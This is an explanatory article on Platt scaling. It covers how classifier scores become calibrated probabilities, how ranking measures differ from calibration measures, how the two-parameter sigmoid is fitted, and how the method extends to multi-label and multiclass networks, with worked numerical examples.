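# Platt scaling: calibrated probabilities and ranking accuracy in neural classifiers

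## What do a classifier's scores say, and how are they judged?

Platt scaling turns a trained classifier's scores into probabilities. John Platt proposed it in 1999 for support vector machines, whose raw outputs are not probabilities. The method leaves the classifier unchanged and uses labelled examples that were not used in training to fit a curve with two parameters, a slope and an intercept, that converts each score into a probability. Neural networks already output numbers between 0 and 1, but these often don't match the frequency of the predicted event, and Platt scaling is a standard way to correct them.

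Platt scaling tends to move a neural network's predicted probabilities closer to the observed frequencies without changing measures of how well the network ranks examples. The reason is easier to see once we specify what a score is and what each measure computes.

### From logit to probability

A binary classifier handles a yes-or-no question about an example, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia. For that question the last layer of a neural network produces a single real number, the logit, written z. It can be as large or as small as you like, and a higher logit means that "yes" is more likely. The sigmoid function then squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

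p = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Solving the sigmoid formula for z gives z = log(p/(1−p)), so a logit is a probability on the log-odds scale. The sigmoid maps a logit of 0 to 0.5, 2 to 0.88, and −2 to 0.12. It maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the formula doesn't ensure that p is correct. We have to observe the outcomes to find out whether 88% of the examples with p = 0.88 are positive.

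Classification tasks with more than one label can be multiclass or multi-label. In *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, Prati and Johari (2026) write the true answers as a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each example and a column for each label. In a multiclass problem, such as identifying a dog's breed from a photograph, every row contains exactly one 1. In a multi-label problem, such as identifying the conditions shown in a chest X-ray, a row can contain any number of 1s, including none.

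The output layer of a multiclass network applies a softmax to all the logits, dividing exp(z) for each class by the sum of exp(z) over all classes, so that the outputs add up to one. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the last logit rises from 0 to 2, the first class drops from 0.67 to 0.42 even though its own logit is unchanged. A multi-label network applies a separate sigmoid to each label's logit. The same logits of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which add up to more than two, and raising the last logit does not change the other two outputs. For evaluation, each label is therefore a separate binary problem.

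### Measuring the order

Discrimination is how well a score separates positive examples from negative ones. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one, with a tie counting as half. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. AUC stands for "area under the curve", which refers to the ROC curve. This curve plots the share of positives that score above a threshold against the share of negatives that do, as the threshold moves across all scores. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a short proof that the area equals this probability.

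Average precision works down a list instead. Sort the examples from the highest score to the lowest. At each point in the list, precision (P) is the share of positives among the examples so far, and recall (R) is the share of all positives found so far. Average precision weights each precision by the recall gained at that step:

AP = Σₙ (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) Pₙ

The documentation for *average_precision_score* in the Python library scikit-learn gives an example small enough to work out by hand. Two positive examples have scores of 0.8 and 0.35, and two negative ones have scores of 0.4 and 0.1. From highest to lowest score, the order is positive, negative, positive, negative. Of the four positive-negative pairs, only 0.35 and 0.4 are in the wrong order, so AUC is 3/4. The first example brings recall to 1/2 at a precision of 1, and the third brings recall to 1 at a precision of 2/3. Average precision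 is therefore 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3, or about 0.83.

Both calculations depended only on the order of the scores. Dividing all four scores by ten would not change which pairs are ranked correctly. *When, Not How Much* (2026), a paper on forecasting rare events, states the general rule that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUC and average precision unchanged.

AUC and average precision respond differently to rare labels. If each negative in the example above appears twice, AUC is still 0.75, since six of the eight pairs are in order, but average precision falls to 0.75 because the second positive now ranks below two negatives. Prati and Johari call measures like AUC skew-invariant, meaning that they don't change with the ratio of positives to negatives, provided that scores within each group keep the same distribution. Precision does change with that ratio, so an average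 precision means little without the base rate, the share of examples that are positive.

### Measuring the probabilities

A model is calibrated when its probabilities match frequencies. The stock illustration is weather: on days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) gives the formal version. Write X for an example, p(X) for the model's output, and Y for the true label, which is 1 or 0. The model is calibrated if, for every value v that it outputs,

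P(Y = 1 | p(X) = v) = v

Calibration is a condition on groups of examples, never on a single example. Another forecaster could give one of those same days a 30% chance of rain and also be calibrated, as long as it rains on 30% of all the days they give that chance.

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a model is. To make one, as scikit-learn's *Probability calibration* describes, you group the predictions into bins by predicted probability, then plot each bin's average prediction on the horizontal axis and the fraction of its examples that are positive on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise.

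An overconfident model gives probabilities that are too extreme. Perhaps 70% of the examples it scores at 0.9 are positive, and perhaps 30% of those it scores at 0.1 are. An underconfident model gives probabilities that are too close to the middle. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) notes in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that some models are overconfident in one range and underconfident in another. A model's probabilities can also be all too high or all too low, which neither term quite covers. For multiclass networks, researchers usually take only the largest softmax output, which they call the model's confidence, and compare it with accuracy.

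Expected calibration error (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number. With n predictions sorted into bins B₁ to B_M,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) × |freq(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in a bin, conf is their average and freq is the fraction of them that turned out positive (or correct, in the multiclass version). Take 100 predictions: 50 at 0.1, of which 10 are positive; 30 at 0.6, of which 15 are positive; and 20 at 0.9, of which 14 are positive. The gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12. The result depends on how one draws the bins, so figures from different papers are only roughly comparable.

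Log loss and the Brier score do without bins. For a single example with label y and predicted probability p,

log loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Brier score = (y − p)²

and in both cases one averages over the dataset, with lower being better. Log loss, also called cross-entropy, is what most neural classifiers minimize in training. It has no upper limit, so a single positive example at p = 0.001 costs almost 7, whereas the Brier score can never charge more than 1.

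Both are proper losses, which means their expected value is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. If an event has a true probability of 0.7, a forecast of p has an expected Brier score of 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p². This is 0.21 at p = 0.7, and 0.25 at both p = 0.5 and p = 0.9. Valdenegro-Toro points out that accuracy is not proper. Forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 both count as "yes" and receive the same score.

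A proper loss is sensitive to discrimination as well as calibration. Scikit-learn's guide warns for this reason that a lower Brier score may belong to a worse-calibrated model that separates the classes much better. Here are the four examples again (positive, negative, positive, negative), with three sets of scores in the same order and one set in no order at all:

| Scores | AUC | Average precision | Log loss | Brier score |
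|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.80, 0.40, 0.35, 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Divided by ten: 0.080, 0.040, 0.035, 0.010 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.48 | 0.44 |
| All near one: 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 1.79 | 0.47 |
| Constant: 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |

The constant forecast ranks nothing, and it still beats two of the sets that rank fairly well on both losses.

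### Good order with bad probabilities, and the reverse

A model can rank patients correctly and still give badly wrong probabilities. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model*, built around a study of prostate cancer, describes a model that predicts a 7% risk for a high-risk patient and 1% for a low-risk patient, when the observed risks are 70% and 10%. The order is correct, but a doctor who took the 7% at face value would underestimate that patient's risk tenfold.

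Prati and Johari's small worked example includes a similar case, a label that is true for three of the four examples. The positives score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 and the negative scores 0.1, so AUC is a perfect 1. Yet the average score is only 0.30 for a label that is true 75% of the time, and the common rule of predicting "yes" above 0.5 finds only one of the three positives.

The opposite failure is to forecast the base rate for every example. If 30% of examples are positive and a model always outputs 0.3, it is calibrated, because 30% of the examples it scores at 0.3 are positive. But its AUC is 0.5, because every positive-negative pair is tied. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) uses such a forecast, which ignores its input, to distinguish calibration from informativeness. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that ECE and other established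 calibration measures can give the constant forecast a better score than reporting the true probabilities. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that a model is good.

### How well calibrated are neural networks?

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on binary tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that this was no longer true. They compared LeNet, a five-layer network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Guo and colleagues associated the problem with larger capacity and weaker regularization, though they did not claim to have shown causation. Part of the reason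 is that a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can still lower its log loss by making its predictions more extreme.

People still tend to cite their result, but it describes the image models of its time. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 image models from 16 families and found that several recent families were both accurate and well calibrated. The best were the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, neither of which relies on convolutions, the sliding filters of older image networks. Using more data for pretraining, the first and general phase of training, had no consistent effect on calibration when Minderer and colleagues compared ResNets pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. They suspect that architecture matters more.

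Newer image models can be underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports that ConvNeXt, with an accuracy of 86.2%, was underconfident and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer with an accuracy of 81.8% had an ECE of 0.038. A comparison of only six models doesn't establish a trend, but it does show that one can't assume the direction of the error.

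Language models follow a different pattern, in which calibration depends heavily on the stage of training. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models, which have only been pretrained, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Models were no longer well calibrated after instruction tuning by reinforcement learning, or when they reasoned step by step before answering.

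Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, measured the effect of post-training on calibration, using the average probability of the words in an answer as the confidence. Across five pairs of models and 22,267 factual questions, ECE ranged from 0.017 to 0.097 before post-training and from 0.262 to 0.400 after it. Accuracy also fell by 8 to 11 percentage points, which explains some of the increase in ECE but less than half. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning, meaning further training on labelled examples for a particular task, can also worsen calibration. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) tracked several language models during fine-tuning and found that their confidence often rose from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next, even where the quality of their output was getting worse.

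Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note a similar pattern in this literature in *Rethinking Early Stopping*: models pretrained in a single pass over a large dataset are often well calibrated, but miscalibration returns with fine-tuning and training over many epochs. There are exceptions, such as the well-calibrated Vision Transformers of 2021, which had been fine-tuned. Still, someone who adds a sigmoid for each label to a pretrained network and trains it for several epochs on a modest dataset has good reason to check the outputs before reading them as probabilities.

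## How is the sigmoid fitted for one label?

### A classifier without probabilities

Platt scaling was first used to obtain probabilities from support vector machines (SVMs), which output only scores. An SVM separates two classes with a boundary that leaves the widest possible margin on either side. It gives each example a score f, positive on one side of the boundary and negative on the other, scaled so that f is 1 and −1 at the edges of the margin. The sign of f gives the predicted class. An example with a score of 1.7 lies further inside the positive side than one with a score of 0.4, but training doesn't tie either score to how often such examples are positive.

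Platt (1999), in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*, wanted probabilities because a classifier often contributes only a small part of a decision. A speech recognizer, for instance, combines the outputs for many phonemes to choose a word. Researchers had already tried several methods. Grace Wahba trained a similar classifier by maximum likelihood, which yields probabilities but loses the SVM's sparseness. An SVM's scores are quick to compute because they depend on only some of the training examples. Vladimir Vapnik's method required solving a system of linear equations for every prediction. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani fitted a bell curve to each class's scores, with the same width for both, and fixed the probability at 0.5 where the score f is 0. Their method therefore had only one number to adjust, while Platt's curve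 has two.

The sigmoid was chosen because the density of SVM scores within each class looked roughly exponential. If the density of positive examples rises as exp(cf) and the density of negative examples falls as exp(−df), the odds of a positive label at score f are proportional to exp((c + d)f). The log-odds are then linear in f, so the probability is a sigmoid of a linear function of f.

### Two parameters and a small dataset

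Platt wrote the curve as

P(y = 1 | f) = 1 / (1 + exp(Af + B))

For a neural network it is more convenient to write the score as the logit z and flip both signs, with a = −A and b = −B:

P(y = 1 | z) = σ(az + b)

Fitting the sigmoid for one label is ordinary logistic regression with one input, the logit. The slope a stretches or compresses the logits, and the intercept b shifts them all by the same amount. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, a logit of 4 becomes 2, and the probability drops from 0.98 to 0.88.

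Suppose a network has scored 1,000 examples for one label, none of them from its training data, with 200 examples at each of the logits −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. (Real logits rarely repeat, but repeated values simplify the arithmetic.) The five groups contain 15, 36, 76, 124 and 164 positives, respectively, or 415 in all. The network is overconfident at both ends. It gives a probability of 0.018 at a logit of −4, where 7.5% of the examples are positive, and 0.982 at a logit of 4, where 82% are. Its average probability of 0.5 is also too high, since only 41.5% of all the examples are positive.

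### Softened targets

One might expect the fit to use the labels themselves, 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. Platt moved both slightly inwards. If the calibration set has N₊ positive and N₋ negative examples, the targets are

t₊ = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2)  t₋ = 1/(N₋ + 2)

With ten positive and ten negative examples, the targets are 0.917 for positives and 0.083 for negatives. For the dataset above, they are 416/417 (0.998) and 1/587 (0.002).

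The formula comes from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior, as *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) explains. Let q be the chance that a new example resembling the positives really is positive, and suppose that every value of q between 0 and 1 is equally plausible at the start. We then see N₊ such examples, all positive, which has probability q^N₊. The average of q, weighted by that probability, is

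∫ q^(N₊+1) dq / ∫ q^N₊ dq = (N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2)

and the same argument for the negatives gives t₋. It is Laplace's old rule for estimating the chance of an event that has never yet failed to happen.

Softening the targets matters most when the calibration set is small and the classifier is good. Suppose every positive scores higher than every negative. With targets of 1 and 0, a steeper sigmoid always fits better, so the slope grows without limit and the probabilities approach 0 and 1. With targets of 0.917 and 0.083, too steep a slope pushes the probabilities past the targets and raises the loss. On the 1,000 examples, softening only changes the fitted slope from 0.503 to 0.500.

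The targets make the fitted probabilities too high on average when a label is very rare. With one positive among 10,000 examples, the positive target is 2/3 and the 9,999 negative targets add up to almost 1. The targets therefore total 1.67 instead of 1, and the fitted probabilities are 67% too high on average. With 20 positives, the excess is only about half a percent.

Users of Platt scaling now often keep the labels at 0 and 1 instead of softening them. Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024) note this in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* and do the same. Valdenegro-Toro presents softening as optional. Softening makes little difference when there are thousands of positives and negatives whose scores overlap.

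### The loss and its minimum

The best a and b are those that minimize the log loss against the targets. Write pᵢ = σ(azᵢ + b) for the fitted probability of example i:

F(a, b) = −Σᵢ [tᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − tᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)]

If we write u = az + b, the loss on one example simplifies to log(1 + exp(u)) − tu. Its derivative with respect to u is just p − t, the gap between the fitted probability and the target. The gradient of the whole loss follows by the chain rule:

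∂F/∂a = Σᵢ zᵢ(pᵢ − tᵢ)  ∂F/∂b = Σᵢ (pᵢ − tᵢ)

Both derivatives are zero at the minimum, and each condition corrects one of the network's two faults. The condition on b makes the fitted probabilities add up to the sum of the targets, which lowers their average from 0.5 to 0.415. The condition on a removes any remaining tendency for the probabilities to be too high at high scores and too low at low scores, or the reverse.

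To see that there is only one minimum, we need the second derivatives, which form the Hessian matrix. With wᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), they are

∂²F/∂a² = Σ wᵢzᵢ²  ∂²F/∂a∂b = Σ wᵢzᵢ  ∂²F/∂b² = Σ wᵢ

The curvature of F at any point (a, b) along a direction (d, e) is Σ wᵢ(dzᵢ + e)². Every wᵢ is positive and every square is at least zero, so F is convex. The curvature can be zero only if dzᵢ + e = 0 for every example, which requires all the scores to be equal. In that case a and b are undetermined, because many pairs (a, b) give the same probability at that one score. Otherwise F is strictly convex, so two correct programs will find the same sigmoid, which is not guaranteed when training the network itself.

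On the 1,000 examples, the loss is lowest when the slope is about 0.5 and the intercept is about −0.5 (A = −0.5 and B = 0.5 in Platt's notation).

| Logit | Positives out of 200 | Observed frequency | Raw probability | New logit | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 15 | 0.075 | 0.018 | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| −2 | 36 | 0.18 | 0.119 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 76 | 0.38 | 0.500 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
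| 2 | 124 | 0.62 | 0.881 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 164 | 0.82 | 0.982 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

The average log loss falls from 0.625 to 0.507. Two parameters are enough to correct the five probabilities because the observed frequencies happen to lie almost exactly on a sigmoid.

The inverse of the Hessian also gives standard errors of about 0.03 for the slope and 0.08 for the intercept. The fitted slope is therefore too far from 1 for chance to explain the difference. With 100 examples in the same proportions, the standard errors would be about three times as large, at 0.10 and 0.25. The overconfidence would still be clear, but the true intercept could easily be zero.

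### Finding the minimum on a computer

In *A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines*, Lin, Lin and Weng (2007) reported a bug in Platt's published pseudocode for the fit, which used the last example's target for every example when adding up the loss. They also questioned the search method, a version of the Levenberg–Marquardt algorithm, which uses a damping number to control the size of each step. Platt's code divided this number by ten after a successful step and multiplied it by ten after a failed one, and Lin and colleagues knew of no proof that such a simple rule reaches the minimum.

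The fit could also run into numerical errors. Exponentials of large numbers overflow, and the logarithm of a probability that has rounded to zero is minus infinity, so Platt's code set log(0) to −200. Most of these zeros came from subtracting p from 1 when p was very close to 1. For example, with a score of 1, A = −64 and B = 0, the true value of 1 − p is about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁸, but the computer stores p as exactly 1, so 1 − p comes out as 0.

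Lin and colleagues avoid the subtraction by using the simplified loss, in one of two equivalent forms:

if u ≤ 0: log(1 + exp(u)) − tu
if u > 0: log(1 + exp(−u)) + (1 − t)u

Neither form ever takes the exponential of a positive number, so nothing overflows, and neither contains 1 − p.

The search uses Newton's method, which approximates F by a quadratic function with the same gradient and Hessian, then steps to that function's minimum. If the step doesn't lower F enough, the program halves it repeatedly until it does. This halving, called backtracking, prevents overshooting. Adding 10⁻¹² to the diagonal of the Hessian handles the case in which all scores are equal. Because F is convex, the procedure provably always converges to a global minimum.

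Fitting the sigmoid to the 1,000 examples takes very little computation. It starts with a slope of 0 and an intercept of log((N₊ + 1)/(N₋ + 1)), here −0.34, which gives every example a probability close to the base rate. The first step raises the slope to 0.40. After the second step, the slope is 0.49 and the intercept is −0.48, and after the third they are 0.50 and −0.50.

"A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines" compares Platt's program, with its bug fixed, to a new one on 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets. On the sonar dataset, both programs reached the same loss in under six steps on average. On the shuttle dataset, Platt's program averaged 589 overflow errors per problem, while the new one had none, and it ended at a slightly higher loss (158.62 against 157.83). The new program has been part of LIBSVM, a widely used SVM library, since version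 2.6.

Almost any modern optimizer can fit the sigmoid, because the problem has two unknowns and one minimum. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) uses L-BFGS, a general-purpose method that estimates the curvature from successive gradients. It also writes the slope as a = exp(α) and searches over α, which forces the slope to be positive. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) uses Newton steps with a penalty that pulls the slope towards 1 and the intercept towards 0, so that a fit to few examples stays close to the model's original probabilities. Even with that penalty, the fit for one group of decisions had a slope of 0.25 and an intercept of −0.45, which lowers the group's median confidence from 0.999 to 0.78.

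### Why the fit needs fresh examples

The sigmoid can be fitted to any labelled scores, but fitting it to the scores of the training examples gives the wrong curve. Training an SVM places many examples exactly at the edge of the margin, with a score of 1 or −1, where new examples need not cluster. A similar problem arises when a neural network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, because the fitted slope can then be above 1 when new examples would give a slope below 1. The scikit-learn guide describes the result as a biased calibrator, whose probabilities are closer to 0 and 1 than they should be. Valdenegro-Toro still lists the original training set as one of two places to fit the sigmoid, but it is the wrong choice for a network that has overfitted.

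Platt considered three ways to score examples with a classifier that was not trained on them. Leave-one-out estimation retrains the classifier for every example, each time without that example, and usually takes too much computation. A hold-out set is simpler. The SVM is trained on 70% of the data and the sigmoid is fitted on the other 30%, but the classifier then learns from less data. Three-fold cross-validation avoids this. It splits the data into three parts and scores each part with a model trained on the other two, so every example gets a score.

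Scikit-learn automates the last approach and offers two versions. By default, it keeps every classifier it trained, each with its own sigmoid, and averages their probabilities. The other version pools all the held-out scores, fits one sigmoid, and attaches it to a classifier trained on the full dataset. This version takes less computation to run, but it assumes that the final classifier's scores behave like those of the classifiers trained on less data.

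Large networks take too much compute to train several times, so practitioners usually fit the sigmoid on a hold-out set. This set should preferably differ from the validation set used for early stopping, which has already influenced which network we keep. In a test with a small network, Phelps and colleagues used half of their 38,500 examples for training and a sixth each for early stopping, fitting the sigmoid and the final evaluation.

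Measuring the improvement also requires examples that the sigmoid hasn't seen. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026), a study of an AI hiring platform, uses cross-validation to avoid setting aside another dataset. Its models predict whether a new hire will still be in the job after 90 days. The study divides each firm's held-out predictions into five folds, fits the slope and intercept on four of them, applies the sigmoid to the fifth, and repeats this until each fold has been held out once. With the predictions grouped into tenths, the average gap between predicted and observed retention fell from 8.4 to 5.4 percentage points at one firm, from 8.8 to 5.9 at another and from 6.3 to 3.8 at a third. Sampling noise probably explains some of the remaining gap, and two parameters may have been too few to correct the rest.

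### When a sigmoid is exactly right

SVM scores looked exponential, but there is a more familiar case in which the true curve is a sigmoid. Suppose that the scores of the positive examples follow a bell curve (a Gaussian) with mean μ₁, those of the negative examples follow one with mean μ₀, and both have the same variance s². A share π of all examples is positive. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of a positive at score z are

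log(π/(1 − π)) + [(z − μ₀)² − (z − μ₁)²]/(2s²)

When we multiply out the squares, the two z² terms cancel. What is left is a straight line, az + b, with

a = (μ₁ − μ₀)/s²
b = log(π/(1 − π)) − (μ₁² − μ₀²)/(2s²)

so the probability is exactly σ(az + b). The slope is the distance between the two means divided by the shared variance.

When logits are overconfident, the fitted slope is smaller. If the two classes have mean logits of 1 and −1 and a variance of 2, the slope is 2/2 = 1. If half the examples are positive, the intercept is 0, so the logits are already correct. Doubling every logit doubles the distance between the means to 4 but quadruples the variance to 8. The slope becomes 4/8 = 0.5, which undoes the doubling.

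The z² terms in the log-odds cancel only if the two classes' scores have equal variances. *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) works through the general case, where a z² term remains and the log-odds follow a parabola, so beyond some point a higher score means a lower probability. Platt considered this a drawback of fitting two separate bell curves. But if the variances do differ, a sigmoid can't follow the true curve either. According to the scikit-learn guide, this can happen when one class is much rarer than the other.

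Gaussian scores are sufficient but not necessary for a sigmoid. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017), in *Beyond sigmoids*, point out that only the ratio of the two densities matters, and that many other pairs of distributions have a ratio of the same form. The scores of the 1,000 examples, for instance, fall into five equal groups and look nothing like two bell curves, yet the fitted sigmoid comes within half a percentage point of every observed frequency.

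Whenever the true curve is a sigmoid of the score, maximum likelihood will find it given enough data, and the calibration error then shrinks to zero, as *proxymate* (2026) sets out. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove something stronger for linear classifiers with Gaussian inputs. Let θ be the angle between the weights that the classifier learned and the true weights. As the calibration set grows, the fitted slope approaches

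cos θ / (L √(1 + c² sin² θ))

where L measures the size of the learned weights and c is a constant of the model. With perfectly learned directions, θ is 0 and the slope only corrects for size. As θ approaches 90 degrees the slope falls to zero, and everyone gets the same probability. The worse the training went, in other words, the flatter the correct sigmoid. In this setting no other function of the score would give a lower expected log loss or squared error, provided that the outcomes follow a probit curve, which the sigmoid closely resembles. The proof doesn't extend to deep networks, though it does suggest why a network that has learned from too little data might need a slope well below 1.

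### Logits or probabilities as the input

The sigmoid can be fitted to a neural network's logit z or to its probability p = σ(z). The choice changes which corrections are possible, even though z and p carry the same information. Most software returns p, which makes it convenient to use.

If a network is already calibrated, Platt scaling should leave its probabilities unchanged. When the input is the logit z, a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 do this, since σ(z) = p. When the input is the probability p, σ(ap + b) = p would require ap + b to equal log(p/(1 − p)) for every p. No a and b can do this, because log(p/(1 − p)) isn't linear in p. The sigmoid can match p at only a few points. For example, a sigmoid that leaves 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 unchanged has a slope of about 5.5 and turns 0.001 into 0.06, which is sixty times too high. For this reason, Kull and colleagues warn that the method can easily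 "uncalibrate" a calibrated classifier. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) says that probabilities first need a transformation such as the logit.

The 1,000 examples show the same thing for a network that does need correcting. The best sigmoid fitted to the probabilities gives 0.10, 0.14, 0.38, 0.69 and 0.76 for the five groups. The observed frequencies are 0.075, 0.18, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82, so this fit is right only for the middle group. The fit on logits matched all five almost perfectly.

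Scikit-learn's sigmoid option accepts either logits or probabilities, so it helps to check which one a classifier supplies. If only probabilities are available, log(p/(1 − p)) recovers the logits, except where p has rounded to exactly 0 or 1. To avoid this problem, *From No-Show Prediction to Operational Action*, which predicts missed dental appointments, restricts the probabilities to between 0.000001 and 0.999999 before converting them.

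The undersampling study by Phelps and colleagues is a more systematic test. When positives are very rare, people often train on all of the positives and only a small random share of the negatives, which saves time and keeps the rare class from being swamped. The resulting model greatly overestimates the risk, because positives were far more common in its training data than they are in reality. Bayes' rule gives the exact correction. If training kept a share k of the negatives, and g is the correct probability within the undersampled data, the real probability p satisfies

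log(p/(1 − p)) = log(g/(1 − g)) + log k

On the logit scale, this correction has a slope of 1 and an intercept of log k. With k = 0.02125, one of the values in the study, the intercept is −3.85, and a prediction of 0.5 becomes 0.021. A sigmoid fitted to logits can make this correction exactly, but one fitted to probabilities can't, for the same reason as before.

Phelps and colleagues simulated data with known probabilities, so they could compare each estimate with the truth rather than with a noisy label. They tried four kinds of model: a perfect one, one whose outputs lean towards 0.5, one whose outputs lean towards 0 and 1, and one that is accurate apart from random noise. Besides the two sigmoids they tested a generalized additive model, which replaces the straight line az + b with a smooth curve. These are the typical errors (root mean squared, in ten-thousandths) with a million calibration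 examples and an average probability of about 2%:

| Model | Sigmoid on probabilities | Sigmoid on logits | Smooth curve on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 30.8 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Leans towards 0.5 | 3.4 | 12.0 | 5.6 |
| Leans towards 0 and 1 | 75.0 | 30.8 | 10.8 |
| Accurate but noisy | 58.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |

Fitting on logits gives a lower error than fitting on probabilities in three rows out of four, and the error is nine times smaller for the perfect model. Probabilities do better in the second row because of how the simulation defines the lean. The model's output there is 0.5 plus a tenth of the true logit, cut off at 0 and 1. Between those limits it is already a linear function of the logit, and converting it to a logit again bends it. The third row's result also follows from the simulation, which passes the correct probability through a steep sigmoid. Taking the logit gives a linear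 function of that probability, so fitting on logits in the third row is the same task as fitting on probabilities in the first, and the error is the same 30.8.

Both distortions differ from the one in the 1,000 examples, which can be corrected by halving and shifting the logits. How often real networks err in that simple way has to be measured. The smooth curve was the safer choice when the shape of the error was unknown and data were plentiful. But for the perfect model, with 100,000 calibration examples and an average probability of 0.2%, its error was more than twice that of the sigmoid on logits.

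The study's only test with a real neural network used forest cover data in which 7% of examples were positive, and the network was trained on a tenth of the negatives. The total log loss on the test set was 523 with the sigmoid fitted to probabilities and 493 with it fitted to logits. The exact formula, which corrects only for the undersampling, gave 500, so the slope and intercept fitted to logits had also removed a little of the network's own error.

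## What changes when every label gets its own sigmoid?

To correct each label of a multi-label classifier separately, we fit one sigmoid per label. Label l gets its own slope aₗ and intercept bₗ:

pₗ = σ(aₗzₗ + bₗ)

The log loss over all L labels is a sum with one term per label. The parameters aₗ and bₗ appear only in label l's term, so the sum can be minimized with L separate fits. Every fit uses the same calibration examples but a different column of zeros and ones. An X-ray that shows pneumonia but no fracture is a positive example in the pneumonia fit and a negative example in the fracture fit.

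The number of parameters grows to 2L, where L is the number of labels. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) study medical coding in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack*, using a dataset of about 53,000 hospital notes and 8,930 codes. Separate sigmoids for these codes would have 17,860 parameters. Computing them takes little compute time, but finding enough positive examples of each code is hard.

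The simpler alternative is to fit one slope and one intercept to all the labels' logits. This corrects only the errors the labels share. Suppose one label's logits are all too high by 1 and another's are all too low by 1. At a logit of 0, the first label is true 27% of the time and the second 73%. Pooled in equal numbers, they average 50%, which is the probability that a logit of 0 represents, so the shared fit leaves both labels at 0.5. Separate fits give them intercepts of −1 and 1 and get both right. Henning and colleagues warn that pooling causes the same problem when measuring calibration. If predictions for all labels go into the same bins, an overconfident label can offset an underconfident one, so they compute the error separately for each label.

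### One-versus-rest in multiclass models

Separate sigmoids can also calibrate a multiclass model. This approach, called one-versus-rest, treats each class in turn as positive and all the others as negative. *Multi-Class Uncertainty Calibration via Mutual Information Maximization-based Binning* (Patel, Beluch and colleagues, 2020) converts a class's softmax output q to log(q/(1−q)) and uses the result as that class's score. The network's raw logit would be a poor substitute because its meaning depends on the other classes' logits.

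The fitted probabilities need not add up to one, so the usual last step is to divide each by their total. If three sigmoids give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, they become 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. But if 60% of the examples with a fitted probability of 0.6 belong to the first class, 0.6 was already correct for them as a group. In *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, Arad and Rosset (2025) argue that the main weakness of such methods is that the sigmoids are fitted without accounting for this division. They also say that separate fits would be justified under category independence, which means that once we know a class's own output, the other outputs provide no further information about whether that class is right.

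Patel and colleagues skip the division, so their probabilities need not sum to one. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (Das, Dasgupta and Dutta, 2025) instead corrects all the classes together. The method takes the logarithm of each class's probability relative to a reference class, fits a linear map with an intercept to these log-ratios, and converts the result back to probabilities that always sum to one. This is exactly Platt scaling on the logit when there are two classes. The map has 9,900 coefficients for 100 classes.

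Multi-label models don't need to divide their outputs by the sum. If their probabilities are calibrated, the sum is the expected number of true labels, which can be any number from 0 to L. For an X-ray with outputs of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, we expect about 2.1 findings, and dividing by 2.1 would cut the first output to 0.42 for no reason.

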